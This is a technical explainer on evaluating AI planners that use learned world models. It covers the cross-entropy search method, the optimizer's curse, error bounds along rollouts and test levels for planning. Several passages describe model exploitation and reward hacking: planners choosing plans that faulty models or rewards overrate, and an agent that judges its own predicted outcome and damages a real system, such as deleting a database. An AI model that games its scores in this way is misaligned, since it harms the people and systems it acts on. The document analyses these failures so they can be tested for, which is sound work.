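# Checking AI planners that simulate possible futures and rank them

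## How a planner simulates futures and ranks them

An AI planner chooses what to do by comparing the likely results of several courses of action. Many recent planners do this with a world model, a model learned from data that predicts what follows from a situation and a proposed action. The planner uses the world model to simulate the future under each candidate plan, scores those futures, and acts on the plan with the best score. Engineers have built such systems for robot arms, cars and software agents that operate web pages. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to control theory and to 1960s cognitive science, where psychologists proposed that people run small simulations in their heads before acting. In these recent planners the simulator is learned, so it can be wrong in ways that nobody has documented.

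### Four roles

Before acting, the system proposes candidate plans, predicts what each would lead to, scores the predicted outcomes, and selects one plan. The world model does only the predicting. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places the planner and the reward, which use its predictions, outside the world model, and *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) makes the same distinction. The evaluator, which does the scoring, may be a fixed formula, a learned function, or another model acting as judge.

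Separating the four parts matters because a bad action can come from any of them. The candidates may not have included a good plan. If they did, the world model may have predicted its outcome wrongly, or the evaluator may have ranked a correctly predicted outcome badly. These faults look the same from outside, since the robot hits the wall in each case, but they need different repairs. For example, more search won't correct a wrong prediction.

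### What the planner is trying to maximise

The state is the full situation at a given moment. A machine rarely has access to it; it has an observation, such as a camera image, and must infer the rest. An action is whatever the machine can do in one step. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, whereas a plan is a fixed list of actions. The reward is a number attached to each step that measures how good the step was, and a cost is the same thing with the sign flipped. The value of a policy π is then the total reward it collects on average:

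$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes, and $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps that count. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.98, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 36% of its full value, and one 100 steps away for about 13%. By a common rule of thumb, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 50 steps for 0.98 and 100 steps for 0.99. Sommer and Schilling set the discount this way, using 0.98 when the goal was 25 steps away and 0.99 when it was 100 steps away.

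Testers can compute the same sum for a single plan twice, once from the rewards that the world model predicts and once from the rewards the plan earns in a trusted environment, meaning the real world or a simulator whose results they accept as correct. Much of the checking of planners consists of comparing these two sums.

### A robot and a door

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tests a world model on a very small problem. Two rooms are separated by a wall with one door, and a robot, shown as a dot on the screen, has to reach a point in the other room. The world model has two parts. An encoder turns an image into a list of 192 numbers, called a latent state, and a predictor takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. The encoder also turns an image of the goal into a latent state.

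To find a plan they use the cross-entropy method, a search by repeated sampling:

1. Draw 300 action sequences at random from a bell curve centred on zero. Each sequence covers 25 time steps, in five blocks of five.
2. Run every sequence through the predictor, feeding each predicted state back in as the start of the next prediction. Such a chain of predictions is a rollout.
3. Give each sequence a cost, $C = \|\hat{z}_H - z_g\|^2$, the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal state.
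4. Keep the 30 cheapest sequences and throw the rest away.
5. Compute the mean and the spread of those 30, and use them as the new bell curve.
6. Repeat from step 1, and at the end return the mean.

In the first round, most of the 300 sequences jitter around the starting point, but a few happen to drift towards the door. If these score slightly better, they shift the mean towards them, and the next 300 samples cluster around them. Some rounds later, nearly every sample goes through the doorway and the search makes only small refinements. Sommer and Schilling run thirty rounds on this task, or 9,000 simulated futures for one decision. Maes and colleagues allowed thirty rounds for a block-pushing task and ten for their other tasks, including the door task. This method is close to standard. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) contains nearly the same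 pseudo-code, and *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) uses LeWorldModel's search unchanged.

As Maes and colleagues point out, the method is not guaranteed to find the best plan. It also works poorly when the machine can do many things at once. Averaging the surviving plans can cause errors too. If the wall has two doors, and half of the 30 survivors go through the left door and half through the right, their average may run straight into the wall.

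Step 3 has a subtler problem. A dot pressed against the wall, with the goal just behind it, is close to the goal in a straight line but has a long way to travel. Sommer and Schilling kept the world model and the search fixed and changed only the score. With latent distance as the cost, the planner reached goals 25 steps away in 84.0% of trials and goals 100 steps away in 13.3%. With a learned critic that estimates how many steps remain, the figures rose to 100.0% and 73.0%. The score matters especially on the longer task because the rollout covers only 25 steps, so the planner must compare routes that are only a quarter complete. On PLDM, an earlier world model of the same family, the critic made little difference to the 100-step result (52.0% before, 49.3% after).

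Sommer and Schilling give a short proof that two world models can both predict perfectly and still rank the same goals in opposite orders. Suppose an encoder $E$ and a predictor $h$ are exact, so that $h(E(s), a)$ always equals the encoding of the true next state. For any invertible matrix $A$, we can replace the encoder with $AE$ and the predictor with one that undoes $A$, predicts as before and applies $A$ again. Every prediction is still exact. But $A$ can stretch one direction of the latent space by any amount, and so reverse which of two goals is nearer to the current state, provided the two goals do not lie along one line from that state. A test of prediction accuracy alone therefore cannot certify the score.

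### Looking again after acting

Small errors accumulate over a rollout because each prediction builds on the one before. The usual remedy is model predictive control, in which the robot plans many steps, executes only the first few, takes a new observation, and plans again. In the purest version, it simulates 25 steps, executes only the first, and discards the other 24.

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) measured how much replanning helps in *DINO-WM*, whose planning setup LeWorldModel follows. On their version of the door task, the robot succeeded 74% of the time when it carried out its first plan to the end and 96% when it could replan. The figures were 80% and 98% for a ball in a maze, and 86% and 90% for pushing a T-shaped block. A planner doesn't have to replan after every step. Maes and colleagues execute all 25 steps before they search again, so their planner doesn't check where the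 dot is in between.

Replanning corrects the robot's starting point but not the world model. If the model has a wall in the wrong place, the next plan will contain the same mistake. Replanning is also not much use after an irreversible action.

World models can be tested open-loop, with each prediction starting from a recorded real state, or closed-loop, with each prediction starting from the model's own earlier prediction. In a closed-loop test, any policy in the simulation also reacts to predicted states rather than real ones. Maes and colleagues train their predictor on open-loop errors, from one real frame to the next, but the planner uses closed-loop rollouts, so a low training error is weak evidence that the prediction at the 25th step is accurate.

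Researchers use "open loop" and "closed loop" in several ways. Engineers also call execution open loop when a machine carries out a plan without taking new observations. Zhou and colleagues call a rollout open loop because no new observations enter it, although it is closed loop by the definition just given. Chu and colleagues distinguish two further meanings of "closed-loop": using a model inside a control loop, and revising the model from evidence gathered in deployment. It helps to check which meaning an author intends before comparing numbers.

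### Searching now or training beforehand

The planners described so far search at decision time. An alternative is to train a policy on rollouts imagined by the world model, then deploy the policy without the world model. The Dreamer series of systems works this way.

The obvious attraction of a trained policy is speed, since it needs no search. Zhou and colleagues needed 53 seconds to find one plan with a fairly modest search of 100 samples and ten rounds. LeWorldModel, with a far more compact latent state, brought planning under a second, but it still searches.

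Search helps testers because it leaves a record of the chosen plan, the outcome the world model predicted for it, its score, and the rejected plans. A tester can then compare the prediction with what happened. A trained policy outputs only an action, and any errors in the world model have already shaped its behaviour. Sommer and Schilling's own system, RP1, falls between the two. They trained a network inside a frozen world model to improve plans step by step, and it needs nine rollouts per decision instead of 9,000.

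### What different world models output

What a tester can check depends on what comes out of the model, and here designs differ a lot.

Latent models output lists of numbers. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the modern line of work to David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who showed in 2018 that an agent could train entirely within simulations generated by its own model. Dreamer extended this to many kinds of task. DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman play in several games without access to the rules, by predicting only the quantities that planning needs. MuZero produces no picture of the future to inspect, so a tester can do little more than compare those quantities with what actually followed.

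Earlier latent models usually learned by reconstructing the image. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) recounts that more recent work drops the reconstruction. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), such as LeWorldModel, learns to predict the latent state of the next frame without generating the image. If the encoder maps every image to the same list of numbers, a failure called collapse, the prediction error falls to zero but the model is worthless. A low error therefore doesn't show by itself that a model works. Maes and colleagues prevent collapse by adding a second training term that forces the latent states to spread out.

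People can't interpret the numbers in a latent state directly, so checking a latent model takes extra tools. One is a probe, a small network trained to read a physical quantity off the latent state. In the block-pushing task, the simplest kind of probe recovered the block's angle from LeWorldModel with a correlation of 0.902, and a more flexible one reached 0.990. Another is a decoder, trained after the model to turn latent states into pictures. Decoded rollouts of a robot arm moving a cube preserved the layout of the scene but not the angle of the gripper. Maes and colleagues also measured surprise, the gap between predicted and actual frames. It jumped when they teleported an object but did not rise significantly when they changed the object's colour.

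None of this tests planning. In the two-room world, LeWorldModel planned worse than PLDM, even though probes read the dot's position almost perfectly from both. Maes and colleagues infer that the fault lies in the dynamics or the search, which seems right.

Given the current view and a sequence of actions, an action-conditioned video model generates the footage that should follow. A tester can watch this footage or compare it with a recording, but realistic footage can make the model seem more reliable than it is. Hou and colleagues stress that a plausible video has limited value for control if it does not change correctly when the actions change, and *AD-E2E-JEPA* treats it as an open question whether realistic video models reliably capture physical laws. The frames also don't include a score, so an evaluator has to interpret them.

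Language models can do the same in text by predicting the next observation, such as the page that appears after a click, the output of a command, or the other party's reply. Predictions about software are the easiest to check because, as Chu and colleagues note, one can run the program and compare. A predicted reply in a negotiation can't be checked this way because there is no program to run.

### Where the score comes from

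The strongest evaluator uses evidence from outside the model. A physics engine can test whether a predicted contact is possible, and a copy of the software can execute the proposed command before the live system does. But these checks are slow. Zhou and colleagues report that a conventional simulator takes about three seconds per step on a demanding task, while their world model makes a batch of 32 predictions in 0.014 seconds. Running 9,000 candidates through the slow simulator is impractical, but running only the top-ranked one may be practical.

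A separate learned critic requires fewer resources. Sommer and Schilling's critic learned from recorded trajectories how many steps separate one state from another, and it corrected a scoring fault on the door task. But on a task with a two-jointed arm, replacing latent distance with the critic lowered the cross-entropy planner's success rate from 98.7% to 88.0%. The critic also depends on the world model, since it uses latent states from the same encoder and takes the predicted outcome as given. When Sommer and Schilling examined RP1's failures with the robot arm, they found that LeWorldModel had predicted a cube attached to the gripper after grasps that missed it. A critic that receives such a state will score it as a successful grasp.

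That leaves the arrangement in which one model both predicts and judges. Planning by latent distance is an example, and the formula makes the difficulty plain:

$$C(a) = \|\text{pred}(\text{enc}(o_1), a) - \text{enc}(o_g)\|^2$$

The calculation takes in nothing from the world except the current image $o_1$ and the goal image $o_g$. If the predictor wrongly lets the dot pass through the wall, the predicted state lands close to the goal and gets a low cost. The search then picks that plan because it looks for low costs, a pattern known as model exploitation. Repeating the calculation repeats the error. A language model that proposes an action, describes the result and then grades its own description has the same problem, because its own text is the only evidence about what the action would do. In both cases, the first independent evidence arrives after the machine has acted. In a simulated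 room, the error wastes a few steps, which replanning may recover, but an agent working on a real system could get that evidence only after it has deleted a database.

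## Why the plan that looks best is usually overrated

The dot plans a route through a wall because of one large mistake in the world model. But a planner tends to overrate its chosen plan even without such a mistake, as long as its scores contain some random error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several investments and an executive picks the one with the highest estimate. The same effect occurs when a planner scores 300 action sequences and executes the one with the highest score.

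### Picking the highest of several noisy scores

Suppose plan $i$ has a true value $\mu_i$, and the planner gives it the score

$$V_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where the error $\varepsilon_i$ is zero on average. Each score is then unbiased, meaning that if we scored plan 7 many times over, the average would come out right. But the planner doesn't pick plan 7 in advance. It picks whichever plan has the highest score, and Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, show what follows from Jensen's inequality, a general rule about averages:

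$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i V_i\right] \;\geq\; \max_i \mathbb{E}[V_i] \;=\; \max_i \mu_i$$

A plan gets the top score partly because it is good and partly because the error in its score happened to be large and positive. On average, the top score is at least as high as the true value of the best plan. The chosen plan can't be better than the best plan, so on average its score is also at least as high as its own true value.

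The effect is easiest to measure when all the plans are equally good and their errors are independent draws from the same bell curve. On average, the winner's score exceeds its true value by about 1.54 standard deviations of the error among 10 plans, 2.51 among 100 and 3.24 among 1,000. If every plan is worth 50 points and the scores have a standard deviation of 5, the highest score among 1,000 plans will be about 66. Searching more plans in this case raises the winning score but doesn't find a better plan.

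Real differences between plans reduce the problem. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper covers three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With no spacing, the winner disappoints by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With a spacing of one standard deviation it disappoints by 0.54, and the procedure picks the right option 73% of the time. With a spacing of two, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. (The original paper had 0.22 where the corrected figure is 0.54, because of a mistake in a simulation, so the curse is worse than its discoverers first reported.)

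Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse concerns the estimate of what a decision will bring, and that the decision itself may still be the best available. Berman and colleagues use an identity to separate how much a planner overrates its choice from how much it loses by choosing the wrong plan. Suppose plan A is worth 10 but scores 9.5, and plan B is worth 9 but scores 11. The planner picks B and overrates it by 2, while the top score is only 1 above the true value of the best plan. The difference between those two numbers, 1, is the regret, or what the planner lost by not choosing A. If B had scored 9.4, the planner would have picked A and the regret would have been zero.

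Averaging over many decisions doesn't correct the overestimate. Gelman considers a decision-maker who may face any of several situations and picks the better-looking of two options in each. The average of the winning estimates is too high, since each went through the same selection. A tester who averages the predicted scores of selected plans over a thousand starting positions will therefore get a precise number that is still too high.

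### Errors that plans share

An error that affects every plan equally doesn't change which plan is chosen. If a world model overstates the battery use of all plans by the same amount, every score is too low by the same amount, and the same plan still ranks first. The ranking can change only if the errors differ enough between plans.

Partly shared errors reduce the overrating but don't remove it. If the errors of any two plans have correlation ρ, the overrating is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.75, the winner among 1,000 equally good plans is overrated by 1.62 standard deviations instead of 3.24. Candidates in one search start from the same state and pass through the same predictor, so their errors are probably well correlated, and the figures for independent errors probably overstate the effect of ordinary noise. However, this correlation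 doesn't reduce the overrating of a plan that enters a part of the state space where the predictor is badly wrong and the other plans don't go.

### Correcting the scores before choosing

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to treat each score as evidence about a plan's value and combine it with a prior, a distribution describing what plans of this kind are usually worth. For bell curves the calculation is short. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatic improvement of the prompts that language models receive, uses it to correct a claimed gain of 29.4% that came from repeatedly keeping the winner of a noisy comparison. If the true values have mean $m$ and standard deviation τ, and the score of plan $i$ has error $s_i$, then the corrected estimate is

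$$\hat\mu_i = m + b_i\,(V_i - m), \qquad b_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_i^2}$$

The factor $b_i$ lies between 0 and 1. A precise score keeps nearly all its distance from the mean, while a very noisy one ends up close to it. This adjustment is called shrinkage.

If plans are worth 50 on average and τ = 5, a Plan A that scores 70 with an error of 5 has a $b$ of 0.5 and a corrected estimate of 60. Plan B scores only 66, but its error is 2.5, so its $b$ is 0.8 and its corrected estimate is 62.8, which puts it ahead of Plan A. When all the errors are the same size, shrinkage lowers the top plan's estimate, but that plan still ranks first.

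A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about the paper, shows how uneven errors can mislead. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labelled with a number of coins. One is labelled 50, which is exact. The other nine labels are each off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of those nine boxes, so the box labelled 50 held the most, even though another was labelled 60.

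To apply the correction, the planner needs the spread of true values and the size of each error. If we had assumed in the example above that τ was 10 when it was really 5, Plan A's corrected estimate would have been 66 instead of 60, and much of the overrating would have remained. Another commenter on the same post objected that the prior is itself an estimate and might hide old mistakes. I think this objection applies mainly to weak priors, since a prior fitted to the measured results of past plans does add information. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same weakness in experiments at Meta by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor, so that the result depends less on getting the prior right.

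The formula also assumes that the plans are interchangeable draws from one population. A planner's candidates fit this assumption poorly, because the search samples each round around the winners of the previous round. Penalizing uncertain predictions, a common safeguard in planning, serves a similar purpose to shrinkage and also requires an accurate measure of the error.

### When a second estimate repeats the mistake

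A tester can instead choose the plan with one set of estimates and value it with a fresh set. If the world model is random, so that the same plan produces a different rollout each time, the tester can simulate the winning plan again with new random draws. The lucky draws that helped it win won't recur, so the new average is an unbiased estimate of what the world model predicts, though that prediction may still be wrong.

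*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large the overestimate can be. The researchers built a synthetic version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work, in which no assignment could beat a random one. They then applied a published method that trains a model to predict employment, optimises the assignment against that model, and evaluates the result using predicted outcomes. The method reported gains of around 60%, when the true gain was zero.

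Bastani and colleagues construct examples in which the false gain can be arbitrarily large even when the model is accurate on held-out data and well calibrated, and researchers use separate halves of the data for choosing and for evaluating. Researchers often cite these safeguards to defend such evaluations. The safeguards can fail because flexible models include a term that pulls predictions towards a default where data are scarce. This term prevents overfitting but creates errors in the same places every time, so two models trained on separate halves of the data can share them. The errors hardly show on the historical data, but an optimised policy makes different choices, for which the errors can be large.

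Bastani and colleagues sampled 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science* and found that 53 relied on this kind of evaluation. The reported benefits may still be real. After the researchers shared their criticism privately, one of the refugee-matching teams developed estimates that don't rely on predicted outcomes and used them to establish gains. But the earlier evaluation couldn't have distinguished a real gain from an imaginary one, and a planner has the same problem when it evaluates its chosen plan with the world model that selected it.

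### How errors grow along a rollout

So far the error has been a single number attached to a plan, but in a world model it builds up one step at a time. The standard result on how fast it grows is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002.

Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, so that the largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount. Let $e$ be the per-step error in total variation, which is the share of probability that the world model puts on the wrong next states. If a robot really slips 3% of the time and the model has it slipping 2% of the time, with everything else correct, then $e$ is 0.01 at that step. If $e$ is at most this large for every state and action, and the rewards are exact, then the predicted value of any fixed policy is wrong by at most

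$$\frac{\gamma\, e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a wrong state can, at worst, eliminate all the remaining reward. The other appears because the model's error can recur at every step.

For $e$ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10, which is useful. For γ = 0.99, it is 99 out of a possible 100, which is almost useless.

Some of that is the fault of the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the lemma lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at each step without limit, and after enough steps this adds up to more than all the probability there is. They instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. At least a share 1 − $e$ of the overlap survives each step, so after 100 steps at 1% error at least 37% remains. With exact rewards, their bound is

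$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

| Discount γ | Largest possible value | Original bound, e = 0.01 | Lobel and Parr's bound, e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 24.5 | 16.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

The bound cannot be tightened without extra assumptions, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches it exactly. There are two states, one that gives a reward of 1 per step and one that gives nothing, and there is no way back from the second. In one model, the agent stays in the good state forever. In the other, it drops out with probability $e$ at each step. If the second model is reality and $e$ is 1%, a world model whose only error is omitting that chance of permanent failure predicts a value of 100 when the true value is about 50. A training set may contain too few examples of rare accidents that end the task.

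The guarantee is weaker still because a planner chooses its policy by optimising inside the model. The model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one selected, so the loss from choosing wrongly can be as much as twice the bound. At γ = 0.99 and 1% error, twice the bound is 99.5 out of 100.

The lemma is hard to use as a test for two reasons. First, $e$ is a maximum over all states and actions, so it can't be determined from an average error measured on recorded data. Second, $e$ suits models that output probabilities, whereas LeWorldModel, the small latent model from the door task, outputs a single next state. If that state differs even slightly from the true one, the predicted and true distributions don't overlap, $e$ equals 1, and the bound allows every step after the first to be worthless. Lobel and Parr mention separate bounds for models in which small differences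 in the state lead only to limited differences later, and these fit latent predictors better.

If long rollouts accumulate so much error, it may be better to plan less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that this can be true even when the rewards that count are far away. A longer horizon gives a better policy if the model is exact, but if the model is estimated from limited data, a policy computed with a shorter horizon can do better in reality. They explain this by the selection effect again: a longer horizon allows more policies to come out as optimal, which gives the planner more opportunities to fit the accidents of its data. But a planner with a short horizon ignores whatever lies beyond it, which may include a goal 100 steps away.

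### Exploitation as a reversed preference

The simulation lemma limits how wrong a predicted value can be, but a planner only needs the order of its options to be right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds a theory on that observation. Write $J$ for the true value of a policy and $\hat J$ for the value that the world model predicts. The model is exploitable, on a given task and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

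$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

The formal definition of "model exploitation" requires only that some pair π and π′ exists where π is better in reality but π′ is better according to the model. Everyday use of the term differs slightly, since it refers to a planner actually picking something because the model is wrong about it.

World models are nearly always exploitable on large sets of policies. The theorem covers any set that contains an open region, meaning some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in its action probabilities. On such a set, every world model is exploitable unless its ranking of the policies exactly matches their ranking in reality, or all the policies have the same value in either the model or reality.

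A policy can be described by the probability that it takes each action in each state. For any policy, one direction of change in these probabilities improves the true value fastest, and one improves the predicted value fastest. If these directions differ, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair, which the model ranks in the wrong order. A small region of policies can avoid reversed pairs only if the two directions agree everywhere in it. For finite problems, the value is a ratio of polynomials in the probabilities, so agreement throughout one small region forces the same ranking everywhere. A model that doesn't rank all policies correctly must therefore have a reversed pair somewhere in the region.

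The result still holds if we consider only sensible policies, whether that means all policies within any fixed distance of optimal or all policies that are nearly deterministic.

A planner that compares 300 action sequences is choosing from a finite list, though, and the theory is less tidy for finite lists. A similar problem is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its stated reward but badly on what its designers wanted. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking as the same kind of reversal, but between two reward functions instead of two world models. They showed that for a finite set of policies, under a mild condition, some stand-in reward always ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing any pair, which it can do by treating some unequal policies as ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that there is no such general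 guarantee for world models.

On a finite list of policies, a world model may well get every comparison right. The paper's counterexample has three policies. One earns the full reward in every state, one earns nothing in any state, and the third falls in between. Every possible world model ranks them in the same order, so there is no disagreement, harmless or otherwise. But correct rankings aren't guaranteed in general, so someone has to check.

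A bad reward function can reproduce, under the true dynamics, any reversal caused by a faulty world model. It does so by rewarding the states and actions that the worse policy visits more often than the better one and penalising those it visits less. A faulty world model can't always reproduce a reversal caused by a bad reward. For example, if the reward depends only on which action the agent takes, and each policy always repeats a single action, then what happens next doesn't affect the score, so no error in the world model can change the ranking.

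### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Tiny reversals are harmless, so the paper also defines a relaxed version. A model is ε-exploitable if there are two policies for which reality prefers one by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. For such a pair to exist, the model must misjudge at least one of the two policies by more than ε. Lobel and Parr's bound limits how large a misjudgement can be, which yields a safe horizon:

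$$H(\varepsilon, e) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/e}}{2}$$

If the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most $H$, no set of policies can have a reversal larger than ε. With an error of 1% per step (the share of probability the model misplaces) and a tolerance of 1 (one step's worth of full reward), the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting the error tenfold, to 0.1%, only extends it to about 33. Planning over an effective horizon of 100 steps with the same tolerance would require an error of no more than about 0.01% at any step. The paper also gives a rougher rule that is easier to remember, which is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/e).

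These are worst cases, and typical cases can be much milder. The paper compares the bound with actual reversals in a problem with three states and an effective horizon of 10, where policies differ only in how often they take one of two actions. One pair of models had $e$ = 0.81, and the bound allowed reversals of up to 8.79, but the largest actual reversal was 0.66. Another pair had a smaller $e$, 0.64, but a much larger reversal, 4.35. A third pair, with $e$ = 0.14, had none. The prediction error alone would not have shown which of the first two pairs was more dangerous.

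The theorems also do not establish whether a planner will ever encounter the reversal. The two misranked policies may both be so bad that no search would return them, or both be good and differ by only a fraction of a point. But a search favors policies with high predicted values, including those the model overrates, so there is reason to expect it to encounter harmful misrankings more often than a random draw from the policy set would. The proofs cover only problems with finitely many states, all fully observed, which excludes a robot with a camera. Testers have to measure the size of the problem for a particular planner by executing the plans it selects.

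## Setting the intended use and testing accuracy on recorded outcomes

Executing a planner's plans is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so testers usually start by comparing the model's predictions with recorded outcomes. How accurate the predictions need to be depends on their intended use. An engineer who only wants a rough idea of where a robot arm will go can tolerate errors that would ruin a search over 9,000 futures.

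### Stating the intended use

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, suggest that developers write down the intended use before any testing. They call the statement a decision contract. For the two-room door task, it might read as follows:

- Tasks: move the dot from any starting point to any goal in the other room.
- Policies: the plans that a cross-entropy search finds with 300 samples per round.
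- Actions: movement commands sent directly to the dot.
- Horizon: 25 steps.
- Use: planning, so a search will optimise against the model.
- What the predictions must get right: the dot's position, and whether it has hit the wall.

The full form has a few more entries, such as whether the model reports its own uncertainty.

A model's intended use does the most to determine which tests it needs. If people will only look at its predictions, testing their accuracy may be enough. If the model will be used to compare a few fixed policies, it has to rank them correctly. If a planner will optimise against it, the model also has to remain reliable when the search favours plans whose value it overestimates. A team that tested a model for comparing five controllers and later connects it to a planner therefore needs new tests, even though the model hasn't changed.

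The entry for actions matters because researchers use the word "action" broadly. Hou and colleagues, for instance, count both motor commands and language instructions as actions. A model that responds correctly to "pick up the cup" may still be bad at predicting what happens when the gripper closes two millimetres further.

### Eight levels of evidence

Yu and colleagues also arrange the existing tests on a ladder of eight levels.

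| Level | Question | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| L0 Visual plausibility | Does the output look like real video? | Image-quality scores, human preference |
| L1 Logged-future prediction | Does the prediction match a held-out recording? | Pixel or latent error |
| L2 Semantic alignment | Does the rollout fit the instruction and the scene? | Ratings by a vision-language model |
| L3 Physical plausibility | Do objects persist, fall and collide as they should? | Physics questions, depth and contact checks |
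| L4 Action controllability | Does changing the action change the outcome correctly? | Comparison of different actions from one starting point |
| L5 Outcome fidelity | Are the predicted rewards and successes right? | Reward error, calibration |
| L6 Policy ranking | Does the model order policies as reality does? | Rank correlation |
| L7 Planning usefulness | Does using the model improve decisions? | Success rate, exploitability gap |

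The order is only approximate. A latent model that produces no pictures has no L0 score but may still plan well. Recorded outcomes mostly provide evidence for L1 and part of L5, while L4 requires tests in which someone sets the action from outside.

Yu and colleagues then surveyed what researchers report. They counted a paper as reporting a level if it gave at least one number in answer to that level's question. Among roughly forty works that use world models to train policies, evaluate them or generate data, L1 and L7 were the most common levels, and many works reported no others. With only these levels, a high success rate is hard to interpret, because it may be due as much to the optimiser or the reward model as to the world model. About a dozen works reported L6. Almost none reported an exploitability gap, the difference between what the model predicts for a plan optimised against it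 and what the plan achieves.

That finding deserves some caution because it comes from a position paper by one group, and Yang Yu co-wrote at least three of the four papers it singles out as good examples. The counts come from the group's own tables, without a full audit of every appendix, though small corrections would hardly change the finding of "almost none". The group also proposes pass marks for robots handling objects on a table: 70% accuracy in ordering the effects of actions, a calibration error of at most 0.15, and 75% of policy pairs ranked correctly. It describes these numbers as illustrative and advises each field to set its own before testing.

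### Errors on held-out records

To test at L1, the tester sets aside recordings that the model did not train on, preferably whole episodes. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so testing a model on a frame next to one it trained on is almost the same as testing it on its training data.

Testers measure the one-step error open-loop and the multi-step error over a rollout in which the model receives the recorded actions. Two models with the same one-step error can differ a lot over many steps. Suppose both misplace the dot by 0.02 cm per step, always in the same direction. After 25 steps, a model whose errors only add up is off by 0.5 cm, while one that also magnifies its existing error by 10% at each step is off by about 2 cm. Testers should therefore report the error at every step up to the horizon in the contract.

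A prediction error is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) compare each predicted video with one that repeats the last real frame. They found this simple baseline surprisingly strong on some tasks.

Recordings are less useful once a policy reacts to the predictions. If the predicted dot drifts left, the policy steers right, and from then on it takes actions that nobody recorded. Testing this closed loop requires a trusted environment. Yu and colleagues warn that many world models that look strong in open-loop tests degrade sharply when the loop is closed.

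Chance also makes accuracy harder to test, because squared error can favour the worse model. A fair test has to score the probabilities a model gives to the possible outcomes. If a pedestrian steps one metre left or right with equal probability, a model that always predicts the middle has an average squared error of 1. A model that predicts left half the time and right half the time has an average squared error of 2, even though its probabilities are correct and the first model predicts something that never happens.

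### Scoring probabilities

For events that either happen or don't, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If $p_i$ is the stated probability of success on attempt $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. If the true chance of success is $q$, stating $p$ gives an expected score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term comes only from the randomness of the outcome, and the first is zero only when $p = q$, so exaggerating or hedging can't improve the expected score.

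Suppose the dot makes ten recorded attempts to get through the door and succeeds six times. Model A gives every attempt a 60% chance. Model B gives 90% to the six attempts that succeed and 20% to the four that fail. Model A is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the attempts it rated at 60% succeeded. Model B is underconfident, since all the attempts it rated at 90% succeeded and all those it rated at 20% failed. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated and observed frequencies, weighted by the number of attempts in each group. It is 0 for Model A and 0.14 for Model B.

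But Model A is useless for choosing a plan, because it rates every attempt the same. The difference shows in their Brier scores, where lower is better: 0.24 for Model A and 0.022 for Model B. Both models would pass the illustrative calibration limit of 0.15, so testers shouldn't rely on calibration alone.

For quantities such as distances, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does a similar job. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent draws from the forecast, and $y$ the recorded value. Then

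$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$$

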